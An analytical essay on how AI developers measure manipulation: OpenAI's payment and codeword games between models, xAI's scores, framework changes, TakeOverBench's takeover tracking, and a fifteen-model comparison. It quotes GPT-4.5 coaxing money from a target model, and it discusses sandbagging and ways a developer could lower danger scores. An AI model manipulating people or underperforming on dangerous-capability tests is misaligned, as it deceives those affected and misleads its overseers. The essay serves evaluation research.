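The figures below are converted from percentages, based on 1,000 payment games per model. GPT-4o got a payment in 11 games and the post-mitigation o1-mini in 7, a difference too small to be meaningful. The pre-mitigation o1-preview got a payment in 258 games and took about $4,600 of a possible $100,000. Deep research took about $21,000.

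Someone who read only the GPT-4.5 system card would think the model had set records in both games, but a version of o3-mini that OpenAI never released had already beaten one result and roughly matched the other. OpenAI calls GPT-4.5's 57% the highest payment rate, although four weeks earlier it had reported 79% for the pre-mitigation o3-mini. It also calls GPT-4.5 the best model at the codeword game, with 72%, when the pre-mitigation o3-mini had won 73%. OpenAI left pre-mitigation models out of the card's codeword comparison, so that claim may be true of the models it did compare.

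### Best on one measure, worst on another

GPT-4.5 got paid far more often than deep research, but deep research took more money than any other model. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and found that GPT-4.5 had developed a strategy of asking for very little. In one appeal it wrote, "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely."

The payment rate and the extraction rate for deep research come from different system cards, but they probably describe the same 1,000 games. If so, deep research received an average of about $58 from each target that paid. GPT-4.5's extraction rate was below 21%, so its average must have been below $37, and presumably much lower if it usually asked for two or three dollars.

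OpenAI attributes the difference to this strategy, which explains why GPT-4.5 took so little but not whether it could have taken more. OpenAI could have tested that by telling GPT-4.5 to get as much money as possible, but it doesn't report such a run. If the extraction rate had then passed 21%, the gap would have come from what the model chose to request. If the rate had stayed low, deep research would have been better at talking a target out of a large sum.

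The ranking of the two models is clearer in the codeword game. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games and deep research won 24%, slightly fewer than GPT-4o. The 48-point gap is too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the dependence between games that share a codeword.

In both September and January, OpenAI remarked that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success" in the codeword game. It did not repeat the remark when it reported the February results, which fit that pattern poorly. OpenAI says that GPT-4.5 scored below deep research on most of its tests of dangerous capabilities, and on a set of freelance programming tasks, deep research solved about 46% and GPT-4.5 solved 20%. But deep research won only a third as many codeword games as GPT-4.5, when it should have won more if the game mainly measured general intelligence.

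The games may reward different skills. The con artist can openly ask for money, so a model that writes good structured arguments may be good at giving a rational target reasons to hand over $58. In the codeword game, the manipulator has to hide its goal. A long-winded model is at a disadvantage there, because each extra sentence is another chance to use the codeword or to dwell on its subject until the target can guess it. GPT-4.5's more natural conversation may have helped it avoid giving the codeword away.

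Another possible explanation for deep research's 24% win rate is that the model often broke the rules by saying the codeword first. The published figure doesn't separate these failures from others. If they made up most of its failures, the win rate would mainly reflect failure to avoid one word and would show very little about the model's skill at steering a conversation.

Whichever explanation is right, these results do not give a single ranking of the models by manipulativeness. Deep research took more money per conversation, while GPT-4.5 got more targets to pay. On the codeword scores alone, deep research would have ranked as the least manipulative model OpenAI had tested, below the model OpenAI was using as the victim.

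### What mitigation changed

In the payment game, the o1 models received far fewer payments after mitigation. Over 1,000 games, payments to o1-mini fell from 148 to 7, and payments to o1-preview fell from 258 to 116. OpenAI attributes this mainly to refusals, so the drop reflects willingness more than skill. o3-mini also received fewer payments and less money after mitigation, but OpenAI gives no post-mitigation figures for it in the text.

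Refusals should not matter in the codeword game, and they evidently didn't for o1-preview, whose win rate hardly changed. But o1-mini's win rate fell by about nine points, from 48.1% to 38.9%. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two runs of 1,600 independent games is about 3.4 points. Reusing codewords across games could widen this margin, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

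The drop may have come from other differences between the two versions. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI says it actively trains pre-mitigation models to be helpful even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer. A pre-mitigation model therefore has extra training as well as lacking the released model's safety training, and that extra training might make it more single-minded in pursuing its goal. Safety training might also change how a model talks in ways unrelated to refusing. If it made o1-mini a little more open about its purpose, for example, the target would find the codeword easier to guess.

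In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI did not plot pre-mitigation models for the codeword game because, it says, "the model does not refuse on this task." By that reasoning, the released version's score already shows the model's full ability, so a second bar on the chart would be redundant.

The o1-mini result is a counterexample, because the released version scored well below the pre-mitigation one in a game that gave it no reason to refuse. The o3-mini results may be another. OpenAI reported 73% for the pre-mitigation version in January and 62% for o3-mini in February. If the 62% belongs to the released version, mitigation lowered the score by 11 points, unless something else about the test changed between the two cards. Mitigation may not have lowered GPT-4.5's score, just as it didn't lower o1-preview's, but readers can't check this from its card.

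OpenAI left pre-mitigation versions of deep research out of both games and gave the same reason, that the model doesn't refuse to play. This is surprising for the payment game, since refusals were the main reason the released o1 models had scored low. In its paragraph on that game, OpenAI also says that safety mitigations "may reduce models' capacity for manipulation", which seems inconsistent with the model not refusing. That sentence is probably left over from the o3-mini card, where it appears word for word. The o3-mini card also contains reused text, as its list of persuasion tests still describes one as measuring how effective o1 is at manipulating GPT-4o.

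If deep research did play the con artist without objecting, OpenAI's safety training was no longer preventing this kind of role-play. That would be consistent with the o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards, where the refusal training listed under persuasion concerns political persuasion. A request for a few dollars from a windfall isn't political.

### Whether the models were getting better

Post-mitigation payment rates generally rose from one system card to the next: 1.1% for GPT-4o, 0.7% and 11.6% for the o1 models, 36% for deep research and 57% for GPT-4.5. Some of that rise is probably due to a change in willingness. Refusals cut o1-mini's payment rate from 15% to below 1%, so GPT-4o may have scored 1.1% because it refused to run a con. GPT-4o won a quarter of its codeword games, which suggests it had some ability to manipulate. OpenAI gives no pre-mitigation score for GPT-4o, so there is no way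 to tell how much of the rise from 1% to 57% reflects greater skill.

Comparing the pre-mitigation versions of o1-mini and o3-mini avoids most of this problem, because both are small reasoning models and neither version had the additional safety training. In four and a half months, the payment rate rose from 14.8% to 79%, the extraction rate from 2.1% to 9%, and the codeword win rate from 48.1% to 73%. The mean gift fell slightly, from about $14 to about $11, so o3-mini took more money only because more targets paid. This is the best evidence in the cards that the models had become more skilled at the games. However, OpenAI mentions the active training against refusals only in the later card, so the pre-mitigation o1-mini may still have refused some of the time.

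The target may have changed too. OpenAI says in every card that it kept the target fixed as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was a live product, and OpenAI kept updating it. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for live models come from their latest versions, and mentions that it had recently trained GPT-4o to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's. OpenAI does not say in its descriptions of the games which version of GPT-4o was the target.

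Other results in the cards suggest that the version of GPT-4o could matter. In one test, OpenAI tells a model not to give away the answer to a mathematics problem, and a user then tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o resisted 62% of the time in the January card and 33% of the time in the GPT-4.5 card. Its scores also fell on two related tests and stayed the same on a third, while o1's scores on all four tests were identical in both cards. OpenAI had most likely tested a newer GPT-4o that was easier to trick. But it may have copied o1's old scores into the new card, in which case the tests could have changed instead.

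A target that is easier to trick would raise every con artist's score. This can't explain the whole rise, because o3-mini scored 79% in January, before GPT-4o's resistance dropped. But a gap of a few points between models in different system cards may reflect changes in GPT-4o as much as differences between the models.

For the September card, OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview, and it notes that the final version did better on several tests. On a set of hacking challenges written for high-school students, the near-final version solved 26.7% and the final version 43.0%. OpenAI gives no game scores for the final version, so users may have received a model somewhat better or worse at the games than the table suggests.

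The instructions are less likely to have changed. OpenAI describes the two games in almost the same words in all four cards, which suggests that it ran the same code each time. But it also says that it tried various prompts, software set-ups and kinds of extra training to bring out the models' abilities, and it doesn't say whether it did so for these games. A more effective prompt for the con artist could raise the payment rate even if the model stayed the same.

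Comparisons within one card avoid most of these difficulties, since OpenAI presumably ran the games at about the same time and against the same target. In the September card, all four versions of the o1 models won the codeword game more often than GPT-4o did. OpenAI summarises this as an uplift of about 25%, meaning percentage points. That figure fits o1-preview, whose win rate was about 23 points higher than GPT-4o's, or nearly double. The released version of o1-mini was only 13 points ahead.

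The codeword scores are the better evidence of a general rise because refusals affect them least. Among released models, the win rate rose from 26% for GPT-4o to 49% for o1-preview and 72% for GPT-4.5. But deep research, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, did worse than GPT-4o. With so few models, an exception that large makes any forecast from the series unreliable.

### The weight of the scores in the risk rating

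OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and decides on the ratings, used tests that the company calls indicators. OpenAI maps the results of these tests to risk levels, and the group looks more closely when a result reaches a threshold. OpenAI labels both games "contextual" in all four cards, and it doesn't give a payment rate or win rate in any of the persuasion sections that would count as evidence of High risk.

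The persuasion ratings did not follow the scores. o1-preview, o1-mini, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all received Medium, although their payment rates ranged from under 1% to 79%. The group also gave the o1 models and o3-mini the same rating before and after mitigation, "to err on the side of caution", even when the score fell. o1-mini, for example, got money from 148 targets before mitigation and 7 after.

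OpenAI based o3-mini's rating on a comparison with human writing, as it had for the o1 models. For deep research it emphasised practicality, writing that someone planning a mass persuasion campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less verbose model. This is a sensible point about propaganda but less reassuring about fraud, because a swindler who takes $58 from each victim who pays can afford a slow and expensive model.

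The GPT-4.5 card is the only one that seems to base its persuasion rating on the games. In a one-sentence summary, OpenAI writes that the model "demonstrates state-of-the-art performance on our contextual persuasion evals." The summary does not explain why this should mean Medium rather than High, and the framework, which defined the levels by a model's effect on people, gave no way to convert game results into levels.

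### What the cards suggest about people

The scores in both games come from conversations between two language models, but the wording of OpenAI's system cards can easily give the impression that the scores measure how well a model manipulates people. OpenAI begins each persuasion section by defining the risk as one of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It then describes the payment game as a test of "models' manipulative capabilities", and in the September and January cards it says the codeword game gives a baseline for a model's "ability to do persuasive harm".

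In OpenAI's defence, the full descriptions in the cards make clear that no people took part in the tests. In the sentence about manipulative capabilities, OpenAI specifies that one model is persuading another to make a payment. The summary tables list GPT-4o as the target and describe both tests as simulated games. OpenAI also concludes only that the o1 models may be better than GPT-4o at getting another GPT-4o to say the codeword.

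The stronger criticism is that OpenAI listed the games under a risk to people without giving any evidence that a model's score predicts its effect on people. In the September card, it checked whether its two human-rated tests of persuasive writing put the models in a similar order, and found that they did. It did not make the same check for the games, where at least one model ranked very differently. GPT-4o had the second most persuasive written arguments of the five versions but the lowest win rate in the codeword game.

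Some journalists did take the scores to be about people. Sherwood News' *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?*, which covered the September card, says in its subheading that o1 is "really good at tricking people". The article correctly explains that both players are AI models, but it introduces the games as OpenAI's way of evaluating how well o1 can persuade people. It also leaves out the scores of GPT-4o, the older model, so readers learn that o1 won about 40% of its codeword games after mitigation but can't compare that with GPT-4o's 26%.

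The Sherwood News article also combines results from two models under the name "o1". The payment rates, about 25% before mitigation and 11% after, are from o1-preview. The codeword win rates, about 50% before and 40% after, match o1-mini's. Readers would conclude that mitigation made one model worse at both games, but o1-preview's codeword score stayed almost the same.

Some coverage of GPT-4.5 was more precise. Windows Central's *Sam Altman on GPT-4.5*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the model as good at persuading other AI models to give it money. This description is as short as Sherwood's but specifies who was persuaded.

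### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI wrote in both of its February cards that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. On April 15 it issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has three Tracked Categories, the risks that the company commits to measuring and guarding against: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The new version dropped persuasion, which was one of the four categories in the 2023 version.

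The new version also set conditions for tracking a capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five, all of which must be met: the danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, says the company will handle persuasion risks outside the framework, including through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

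Persuasion would have had difficulty meeting at least two of the five conditions. The repeated exposure that OpenAI had seen in real influence operations is hard to measure before release, and its effect builds gradually, so the danger is not obviously immediate. The games did little to solve either problem, because OpenAI had no way to estimate harm from the precise numbers they produced.

Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that the framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. He was not writing about persuasion, but the games show why such tests can matter, because the highest payment rate OpenAI reported in these four cards came from a version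 of o3-mini specially trained not to refuse requests.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk category. On this reading, OpenAI still considers persuasion a problem but no longer thinks a developer should settle it by testing each model before release.

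A blunter objection appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls dropping persuasion the big change its writer is "definitely not okay with", and says that including it was one of the best things about the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it. The post adds that persuasion did not even become a Research Category. OpenAI created these categories for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria, and says it is developing threat models and better tests for them. The categories include long-range autonomy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

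OpenAI had recently called persuasion a real risk and admitted that it needed better tests for it, so persuasion seems to fit the purpose of a Research Category. OpenAI could reply that its misuse investigations observe campaigns against real people, which the games never did. But investigators can find a campaign only after someone has started it, and tests before release are meant to show what a model could do before anyone has tried. OpenAI released its next models, o3 and o4-mini, under the new framework. The Safety Advisory Group judged them on the three Tracked Categories and gave no grade for persuasion.

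## Manipulation tests in developers' reports since 2025

Four months after OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a model's score in OpenAI's codeword game. It published scores for two later models, then left the game out of its July and August 2026 model cards. xAI had formally named harmful manipulation as a risk two weeks before the July card.

### xAI's codeword scores

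For all three scores, the target was Grok 3 Mini, a smaller xAI model, in a version that answers without reasoning first. Each game lasted at most 15 turns. xAI removed the tested models' safeguards beforehand, so the scores should reflect their ability to manipulate more than their willingness.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives Grok 4 a win rate of 12%. xAI explains that it tests persuasiveness because people could use a more persuasive model to manipulate others at scale, but it draws no conclusion from the score. Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) put the new model's win rate at zero. xAI noted the poor result and wrote that it did not believe the model posed risks "due to advanced persuasion capabilities".

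xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a win rate of 8%, in a section on harmful manipulation. xAI describes the danger there as models with a superhuman ability to manipulate people's beliefs, which could drive large disinformation campaigns. It calls the codeword game "particularly simple" and argues that a model that does poorly at it is unlikely to pose a significant risk.

That argument assumes that any dangerous manipulator would also be good at the codeword game. OpenAI's deep research is evidence against this because it did badly at the codeword game but took the most money in the payment game. A model could also write disinformation that thousands of people believe and still be very bad at hiding a codeword.

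It is also unclear what xAI is comparing the score with when it calls it poor. In the same table, xAI gives human results for most of its biology tests. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with a human baseline of 22%. The table has no human result for the codeword game, so readers can't tell whether a person would get Grok 3 Mini to say the word more than 8% of the time.

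### What could explain a score of zero

Grok 4.1's win rate of zero is odd, because Grok 4 had won about one game in eight against the same target. xAI also presented Grok 4.1 as more natural and fluid in dialogue than its predecessors, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's testers found natural to talk to, had won 72% of its games against GPT-4o.

Luck is a possible explanation, because xAI does not say how many games it played. A model with a 13% chance of winning each game would lose 20 in a row about 6% of the time and 50 in a row about 0.1% of the time.

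Grok 4.1 may also have failed for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as saying the codeword itself in many games. Or it may have been reluctant to hide its purpose. xAI had relied mainly on written instructions to keep Grok 4 honest, but it trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, and trained behaviour is harder to remove for a test. However, Grok 4.1 lied slightly more often than Grok 4 in xAI's own honesty test, so this explanation is not very convincing. xAI publishes only the win rate. Separate counts for each kind of failure, like those from the 20-game trial of the public version, would help to show why Grok 4.1 failed.

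The smaller differences are also hard to interpret. In its two later cards, xAI gives Grok 4's win rate as 13% instead of the original 12%. It may have rounded 12.5% down the first time and up later, or it may have run the game again. The gap between Grok 4's 13% and Grok 4.20's 8% would be within the 95% margin of error if each model had played 100 games, but well outside it with 1,600 independent games. The April card compares Grok 4.20 only with Grok 4, so readers see a modest decline rather than a fall to zero followed by a partial recovery.

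### How the scores compare with OpenAI's

Grok 4's 12% and GPT-4o's 26% don't show which model is better at the game, because xAI used Grok 3 Mini as the target and OpenAI used GPT-4o. Grok 3 Mini might write shorter answers, which would give the codeword fewer chances to appear. GPT-4o does not reason, so it should be worse at guessing the codeword and therefore easier to beat. xAI could have compared the models more directly by running GPT-4o as the tested model against Grok 3 Mini, but it reports no such run.

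The games may also have been shorter than in other versions. If xAI counts each message as a turn, its models had only seven or eight messages to get the codeword, about half the public version's default. xAI does not publish its codewords either, and a list with more rare words would probably lower every score.

Comparisons among the Grok models are more reliable, since xAI describes the same target and turn limit each time. They show no improvement at the game between August 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, Grok's success rate on a set of hacking challenges rose from 43% to 53%. xAI's results do not fit OpenAI's earlier remark that more intelligent models tended to do better at the codeword game.

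### The cards without the game

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, include neither of OpenAI's games and no other test of how well the model can manipulate. The nearest results are for dishonesty and sycophancy, which xAI has reported for all five models.

| Model | Date of card | Codeword win rate | Dishonesty | Sycophancy |
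|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 12% | 43% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 0% | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 8% | 27% | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | – | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | – | 1.90% | 0.04% |

The dishonesty figures come from versions of MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives in a neutral setting. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one. xAI changed both tests during the series. For example, from July it no longer counted obvious role-play as lying, so the drop in dishonesty from 27% to under 1% does not necessarily mean that the model became that much more honest.

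Tests of lying and sycophancy don't measure skill at manipulating people. A model could lie in half its answers and convince nobody, and a sycophantic model gives way to the user. xAI nevertheless listed sycophancy under "Manipulation" in its two 2025 model cards, and the codeword game under "Persuasion". In April 2026 it moved the codeword game to "Manipulation". Comparing the "Manipulation" results for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 would therefore mean comparing sycophancy with the win rate in the codeword game.

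Some of xAI's other tests are closer to the ways a chatbot might affect its users' beliefs. In April, xAI used an automated auditing tool to check how often its models validated a user's persistent delusions, and found rates of 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20. In July, it tested whether Grok 4.5 favoured one side of contentious questions and found bias in 20.4% of cases. A model can mislead many people in these ways without being told to persuade them. But both tests measure only what the model writes, not whether a reader would believe it.

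### What xAI's frameworks require

In December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The framework has no test or limit for manipulating people. Its two numerical conditions for releasing a model are that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it lies on less than half of the MASK test. Grok 4.1, with a dishonesty rate of 49%, would only just have met the second condition. xAI did not include the codeword game among the framework's tests, although it had published a score for the game six weeks earlier.

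xAI wrote this framework to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk does touch on fraud. It covers a model that commits "theft by false pretense" without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A con artist that took $58 from each victim, as deep research did from each target that paid, would need more than 17 million victims to reach the financial threshold, and all of the losses would have to count as one incident. A swindler who used a model to write his messages would fall outside this part of the definition, because a person would be in charge.

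The replacement framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risk domains. xAI defines it as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. The other three domains are weapons, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model. The framework has a subsection on how xAI addresses each of those three, but it has none for harmful manipulation and includes no test or threshold for it.

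In April 2026, xAI published a manipulation test that its framework did not require. In July, two weeks after naming manipulation as a primary risk, it published the Grok 4.5 model card without one. This does not necessarily break its commitments. xAI promises to fully assess its models' risks at least once a year and to document the results, but it may have tested Grok 4.5 for manipulation without publishing the outcome, and outsiders would not be able to tell whether it had.

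### The EU Code and Google DeepMind's threshold

xAI took its four domains from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written a specimen framework for an imaginary developer. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the specimen draws mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security. An earlier version, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), lists the same four risks and calls them systemic, meaning that they could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. One con artist who gets ten dollars for a false dog shelter is no systemic risk, but a model that runs the same con on millions of people might be.

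xAI's June framework, which follows the Code, accepts many kinds of evidence. Its list of possible evaluations includes benchmarks, simulations, attacks by human testers, and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. xAI also says it will collect other information, such as records of past incidents and research on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

The codeword game could qualify as a benchmark or a simulation. But xAI also promises that its evaluations will be "state-of-the-art", which would be hard to claim for a game it has called particularly simple. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on people show that a developer can collect more direct evidence.

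Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without suitable safeguards. This one concerns models with "powerful manipulative capabilities". A win rate in the codeword game would be weak evidence that a model had reached it, because no person takes part. A developer could still use the game as an inexpensive early warning and start a study with people when a model's score rises sharply. An early warning must be unlikely to miss a dangerous model, though, and deep research's mixed results are a reason to doubt that the codeword game meets that requirement.

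Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, alongside those for weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy and loss of control. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

### TakeOverBench and the missing scores

Developers report so little that a public record of scores from many models could be useful. TakeOverBench is an attempt at one. Two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026 to track how close AI systems are to being able to take control from humans. PauseAI advocates a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, and the Observatory tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate.

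TakeOverBench matches public benchmarks to the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, using the codeword game to represent persuasion and manipulation. The site also describes four scenarios for an AI takeover and links each to the capabilities it would require. A model's success at getting another model to say a codeword therefore forms part of an estimate of how near humanity is to losing control.

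TakeOverBench chose the codeword game partly because the studies with people often did not compare several models. It acknowledges that persuasion has other dimensions and that persuading a model may differ in kind from persuading a person. It encourages researchers to measure new models' persuasiveness regularly in controlled, ethical experiments with people.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 share the highest score in the table, 60%. GPT-4o Mini scored 50%. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta, scored 25%, almost the same as the 26% that OpenAI reported for the much larger GPT-4o. Either the table's games were easier or the small model was lucky. The table does not list who ran the games or which model was the target.

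The newest model in the table dates from February 2025, and by spring 2026 the page showed 13 months without an update. The organisers display this number to encourage people to run old benchmarks on new models. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, Otto (2026) complains that nobody knows how the latest models score on many leading benchmarks. A team member says in the comments that they took their data from public leaderboards and system cards where possible.

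The table omits newer codeword scores that developers had published in their model cards, including all of xAI's results and the 72% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Adding them would have made the table more complete but probably more misleading. If the site plotted each new model's score, Grok 4's 12% would look like a sharp drop from Gemini's 60%. If it plotted only the best score so far, Grok 4 would not appear and progress would seem to have stopped. Neither chart would show whether models had become more manipulative, because xAI's models faced a different target from OpenAI's.

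Even with a consistent target, someone would have to decide what score is dangerous. TakeOverBench faced this problem with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. The site originally set 100% at eight hours. Thomas Kwa commented that METR's working lower bound for a takeover was 40 hours, though he later called this more of an initial guess. The organisers adopted the 40-hour figure within a week, which cut every model's percentage on that scale to a fifth of what it had been. Nobody in the discussion proposed an equivalent for the codeword game, where a score of 100% would mean that a model always beat one particular target, which might be easy to beat.

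A reader on LessWrong worried that careless companies would train their models to score well on the benchmarks that TakeOverBench.com tracks. The site's organisers say, in their reply to comments on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, that many of the dangerous skills have little commercial value, so companies have little reason to train for high scores. But a company might prefer a low score on a test of danger. It could get one by choosing a difficult target, allowing fewer turns or making little effort to bring out the model's ability. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but its reassuring conclusions depend on low scores, and it has not published enough about its setup for others to check them.

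A tracker would be more informative if its organisers ran the games themselves. They could choose a target whose weights anyone can download, so that no company could update or withdraw it, and test every new model against it with the same codewords. The 20-game trial of the public version suggests that a small group could do this. The results would at least show a trend in one skill against one opponent. TakeOverBench's organisers say they only track scores on existing benchmarks, so they depend on others to run the games.

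## Fifteen models compared on both games and seven other tests

Dementaviciute and colleagues played both games with fifteen models, always against the same target, and gave the same fifteen models seven other automated tests of persuasion. TakeOverBench lacks this kind of comparison. The nine rankings look quite different. Seven different models came first in at least one ranking, and Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, came first on two tests and last on another.

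### The nine tests

The main source for the tests was *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), a review of 30 automated methods that also had Dementaviciute as first author. She and her colleagues kept only tests with public code that they could get to run. They also left out tournaments such as social deduction games, because a model's score depends on which other models are playing.

| Test | What the tested model has to do | Kind |
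|---|---|---|
| Payment game | Con the target out of some of its $100 | Manipulation |
| Codeword game | Get the target to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation |
| False claim | Write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Manipulation |
| Misleading debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate with two copies of the target | Manipulation |
| Opinion | Win the target over to a claim about a social or political issue | Rational persuasion |
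| Justification | Explain why one of two debate arguments is the better choice | Rational persuasion |
| Meat reduction | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational persuasion |
| Rewriting | Make a text by a human writer more persuasive | Rational persuasion |
| Harmless request | Talk a reluctant target into something harmless | Rational persuasion |

The labels in the last column are rough. For example, the instructions in the harmless-request test give the tested model a list of fifteen manipulative strategies it may use. Dementaviciute and colleagues still label the test rational persuasion, because a model can reach the goal without manipulating anyone.

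GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly cheap OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers, was the target in all seven tests that need one. GPT-4o judged the tests that needed a judge. In three of the original tests, each model was its own target, so a gullible model could score well by persuading itself. Using the same target for every model removes that problem.

The researchers ran ten small or medium-sized models on their own hardware, from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They used the other five, which they treat as the frontier models, through the developers' servers: Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5. All fifteen had their final safety training.

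Each model played 250 payment games and 50 codeword games, one for each codeword. The payment score is the mean donation over all games, which is the extraction rate in dollars.

### Rank correlation and reliability

Dollars and win rates are different units, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compare the order in which each test places the models. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

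*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two tests and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. These are invented scores for five models:

| Model | Mean gift | Place | Codeword win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
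| A | $22 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
| B | $15 | 2 | 70% | 1 |
| C | $9 | 3 | 40% | 3 |
| D | $4 | 4 | 10% | 5 |
| E | $1 | 5 | 20% | 4 |

The two rankings differ by one place for four of the models and match for model C, so the squared differences add up to 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. If model A refuses to play the codeword game and scores zero, it drops to last place, the models below it move up, and the squared differences add up to 22. The correlation falls from 0.8 to −0.1, although no model's ability at either game has changed.

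A low correlation can also come from noise. If luck decided most codeword games, the win rates would not correlate with any other test, or even with a second run of the same game. Split-half reliability checks for this by correlating the models' win rates on two random halves of the 50 codewords, across 100 different splits.

Each half contains only 25 games, so the correlation between halves, *h*, understates how reliable the full test is. The usual correction is the Spearman-Brown formula, 2*h* / (1 + *h*). A correlation of 0.94 gives a reliability of 0.97, the value for both games.

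The expected correlation between two tests is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.97 for the two games. If the games' rankings of the models correlate much less than that, playing more games would not make the rankings agree.

However, a test can be highly reliable without measuring persuasion, because a model that refuses every game scores zero on both halves and so looks perfectly consistent. The codeword game is still reliable when refusals are excluded, at 0.96. The payment game has no such figure because, without refusals, none of its 250 games has a score for all fifteen models.

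### How far the rankings agree

Eight of the nine tests were reliable enough to compare. The misleading debate was not, mainly because a cap of 512 tokens on each message cut some arguments short. Across the eight, the correlation between two tests' rankings of the models averages 0.25, and the highest is 0.73. Correcting for noise raises the average to 0.29, which is still below 0.7, a common standard for two tests that claim to measure the same thing.

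The table gives the results for each test, including its correlation with a score for general capability.

| Test | Split-half reliability | Correlation with the average ranking on the other eight tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Meat reduction | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Opinion | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rewriting | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
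| Codeword game | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Harmless request | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Misleading debate | 0.74 | 0.39 | – |
| Payment game | 0.97 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False claim | 0.98 | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The five tests of rational persuasion correlate moderately with each other, at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulation tests have almost no correlation with each other (0.03) or with the rational persuasion tests (0.06).

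The two games differ greatly, which that second average doesn't show. The codeword ranking resembles the overall pattern about as closely as the rewriting test's does, while the payment game's ranking has much less in common with the others. The average for manipulation is low in large part because the false-claim test's ranking runs opposite to most of the others.

Models' scores on the two games are also only weakly correlated. The averages that Dementaviciute and colleagues give for overlapping groups of tests imply a correlation of about 0.17, although rounding means it could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.26. In OpenAI's earlier system cards, deep research took the most money but won the fewest codeword games. That result looks less unusual now that fifteen models from nine developers have been compared. If a developer reports only one of the games, readers can tell very little about how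 its model would do at the other.

The average correlation across the eight tests is 0.00 among the five frontier models, compared with 0.35 among the ten smaller ones. Most of the tests rank the weakest models near the bottom but rank the rest differently. This is awkward for developers and regulators, who mostly want to know about the strongest models. But five models is a very small sample, and as the invented example shows, one refusal can eliminate a strong correlation in a group that size. Some of the differences in how the tests rank frontier models therefore probably come from which tasks each model refuses to do.

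### Refusals

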